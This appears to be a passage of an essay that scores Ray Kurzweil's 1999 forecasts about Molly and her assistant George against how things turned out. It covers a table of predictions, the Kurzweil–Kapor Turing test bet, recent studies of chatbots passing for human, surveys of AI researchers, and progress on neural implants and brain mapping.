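| 2009 | A caller appears on video as a St. Bernard | Webcam effects did this crudely | Routine |
| 2009 | Stocks keep rising | The Dow was only slightly higher than at the start of 1999 | Far higher, but too late for her claim |
| 2009 | Most cancers are no longer major killers | Cancer killed over 500,000 Americans a year | Over 600,000 a year |
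| 2019 | Virtual reality is on almost all the time, through lenses | Some people had headsets, mostly for games | Most people still use ordinary screens |
| 2019 | Children must swallow tracking devices | Parents tracked phones and watches | The same |
| 2019 | George finds information and is good company | Siri and Alexa answered simple questions | Chatbots do both |
| 2019 | A computer loses a Turing test but fools some judges | No program could keep this up for long | Programs have passed short tests |
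| 2029 | Spinal implants supply touch in virtual reality | Not yet due | A few paralysed volunteers have felt touch through brain implants |
| 2029 | Nanobots in the blood watch for illness | Not yet due | Not in medical use |
| 2029 | AI magistrates make most of the decisions in their courts | Not yet due | Human judges decide, some with AI help |

The most accurate forecasts in Molly's world were about things that happen on a screen. Image transformers like hers, which change how a person looks on a video call, are now ordinary. In 2021 a Texas lawyer accidentally used one in a court hearing and appeared before the judge as a kitten. AI assistants like Molly's George came later than forecast, but people now tell chatbots about their day as she tells him about hers.

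The tracker is a more interesting failure because parents can now track their children by phone, as Molly wanted to, without putting anything inside them. A child can still avoid being tracked by leaving the phone at a friend's house. In 2017 American regulators did approve a pill with a sensor that signals when a patient has swallowed it, but the sensor then passes out of the body, whereas Molly's trackers settle in the cells.

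The forecast about magistrates could still prove nearly right. Molly says they are officially agents of a human judge, though they make most of the decisions. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. It drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it. If the reviewers nearly always agree with the draft, the system will closely resemble the one Molly describes, though it is a long way from covering most court cases.

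### The bet on 2029

When he introduces the Molly of 2029, Kurzweil tells her that he needn't worry about being "embarrassed for at least a few decades". Most of that time has passed. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge converses with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. The $20,000 stake will go to a foundation of the winner's choice.

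Under their rules, each of three judges interviews the computer and three humans for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must also rank at least as high as two of the three people in the judges' rankings.

Some programs can now pass for human in short conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. It did much worse without those instructions. Judges chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

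This doesn't settle the bet, because five minutes is a short time in which to detect a computer. In the Turing test that Molly describes in 2019, she takes about twenty minutes to work out which is the computer. She recognizes it because it doesn't sound sympathetic enough when it talks about being angry with its daughter. Lack of sympathy is no longer a common complaint about chatbots. The models of late 2026 are also much stronger than GPT-4.5, so Kurzweil has a good chance of winning if somebody builds one that can hide how much it knows for two hours.

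Kurzweil has also prepared for losing his bet with Kapor. In his film of *The Singularity Is Near*, his character Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would win the money in that case, but argues that his own vision of the future would still be essentially correct. He has a point, since Kapor's doubts were never about a four-year delay.

Passing for human in a conversation is easier than matching people at everything. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A survey one year earlier had put that date at 2060. Kurzweil's date seemed eccentric in 1999, but it no longer does, because models have improved a lot since the 2023 survey and some leading researchers now expect human-level AI before 2030.

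### George without the implants

Merging also requires connecting machines to the brain, and the book's forecasts for this are much further behind schedule. In the 2029 chapter, a range of neural implants is becoming available to improve perception, memory and reasoning. Molly studies for her census work with an implant that feeds her the material already organised.

The best-known implants of 2026 mainly carry signals out of the brain. Elon Musk's company Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024 and had about twenty users by early 2026. These users have severe paralysis or similar conditions, and the device lets them control computers by thinking. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant had turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into words with up to 97 per cent accuracy. This is wonderful for someone who can't speak,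 but it restores an ability that most people already have.

Putting information into the brain is harder than reading it out. Researchers in Pittsburgh have made a paralysed man feel touch in his hand by stimulating his brain, and in 2021 they reported that this roughly halved the time he needed to handle objects with a robotic arm. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that patterned stimulation improved memory by about a third in simple tests of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. These experiments suggest that Molly's implants are possible, but nobody can buy one, and a healthy person like Molly is unlikely to have one by 2029.

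A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 noticed the same split, and thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Kurzweil's own theory should have made him more careful, because he applies his law of accelerating returns only to information technologies. The law says that technology speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. When critics asked why razors hadn't kept gaining blades, he replied that shavers aren't an information technology yet. But he argues that medicine has become one, now that scientists can read the genome.

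The price of reading a genome did fall quickly, from $2.7 billion for the first one to a few hundred dollars now. But the 2019 chapter puts life expectancy at over a hundred, and the American figure that year was just under 79. Faster computers can help design a drug or an implant, but doctors still have to test it in people, and it sometimes takes years to learn its effects.

Kurzweil could answer that advanced AI will do the missing biology. It may well speed up the research, but it can't do much to shorten the waiting. Another problem is that AI succeeded by a different route from the one he expected. In the 1999 book, scientists scan the brain, work out how its regions compute and copy the methods into machines. The same scans later make uploading possible, so progress in AI brings Molly's transfer closer. Today's language models learned mainly from enormous amounts of text. In the 2029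 chapter, computers have also read everything people have written, which was a much better guess. Brain mapping has moved more slowly. By 2025 scientists had mapped the wiring of a whole fruit fly brain and of about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, still far short of the whole human brain that Molly's transfer would require.

In 2029, Molly complains that learning is still tedious even with her implant, and says that George whispers to her when she is puzzled. A student in 2026 can get that kind of whispered help through an earphone.
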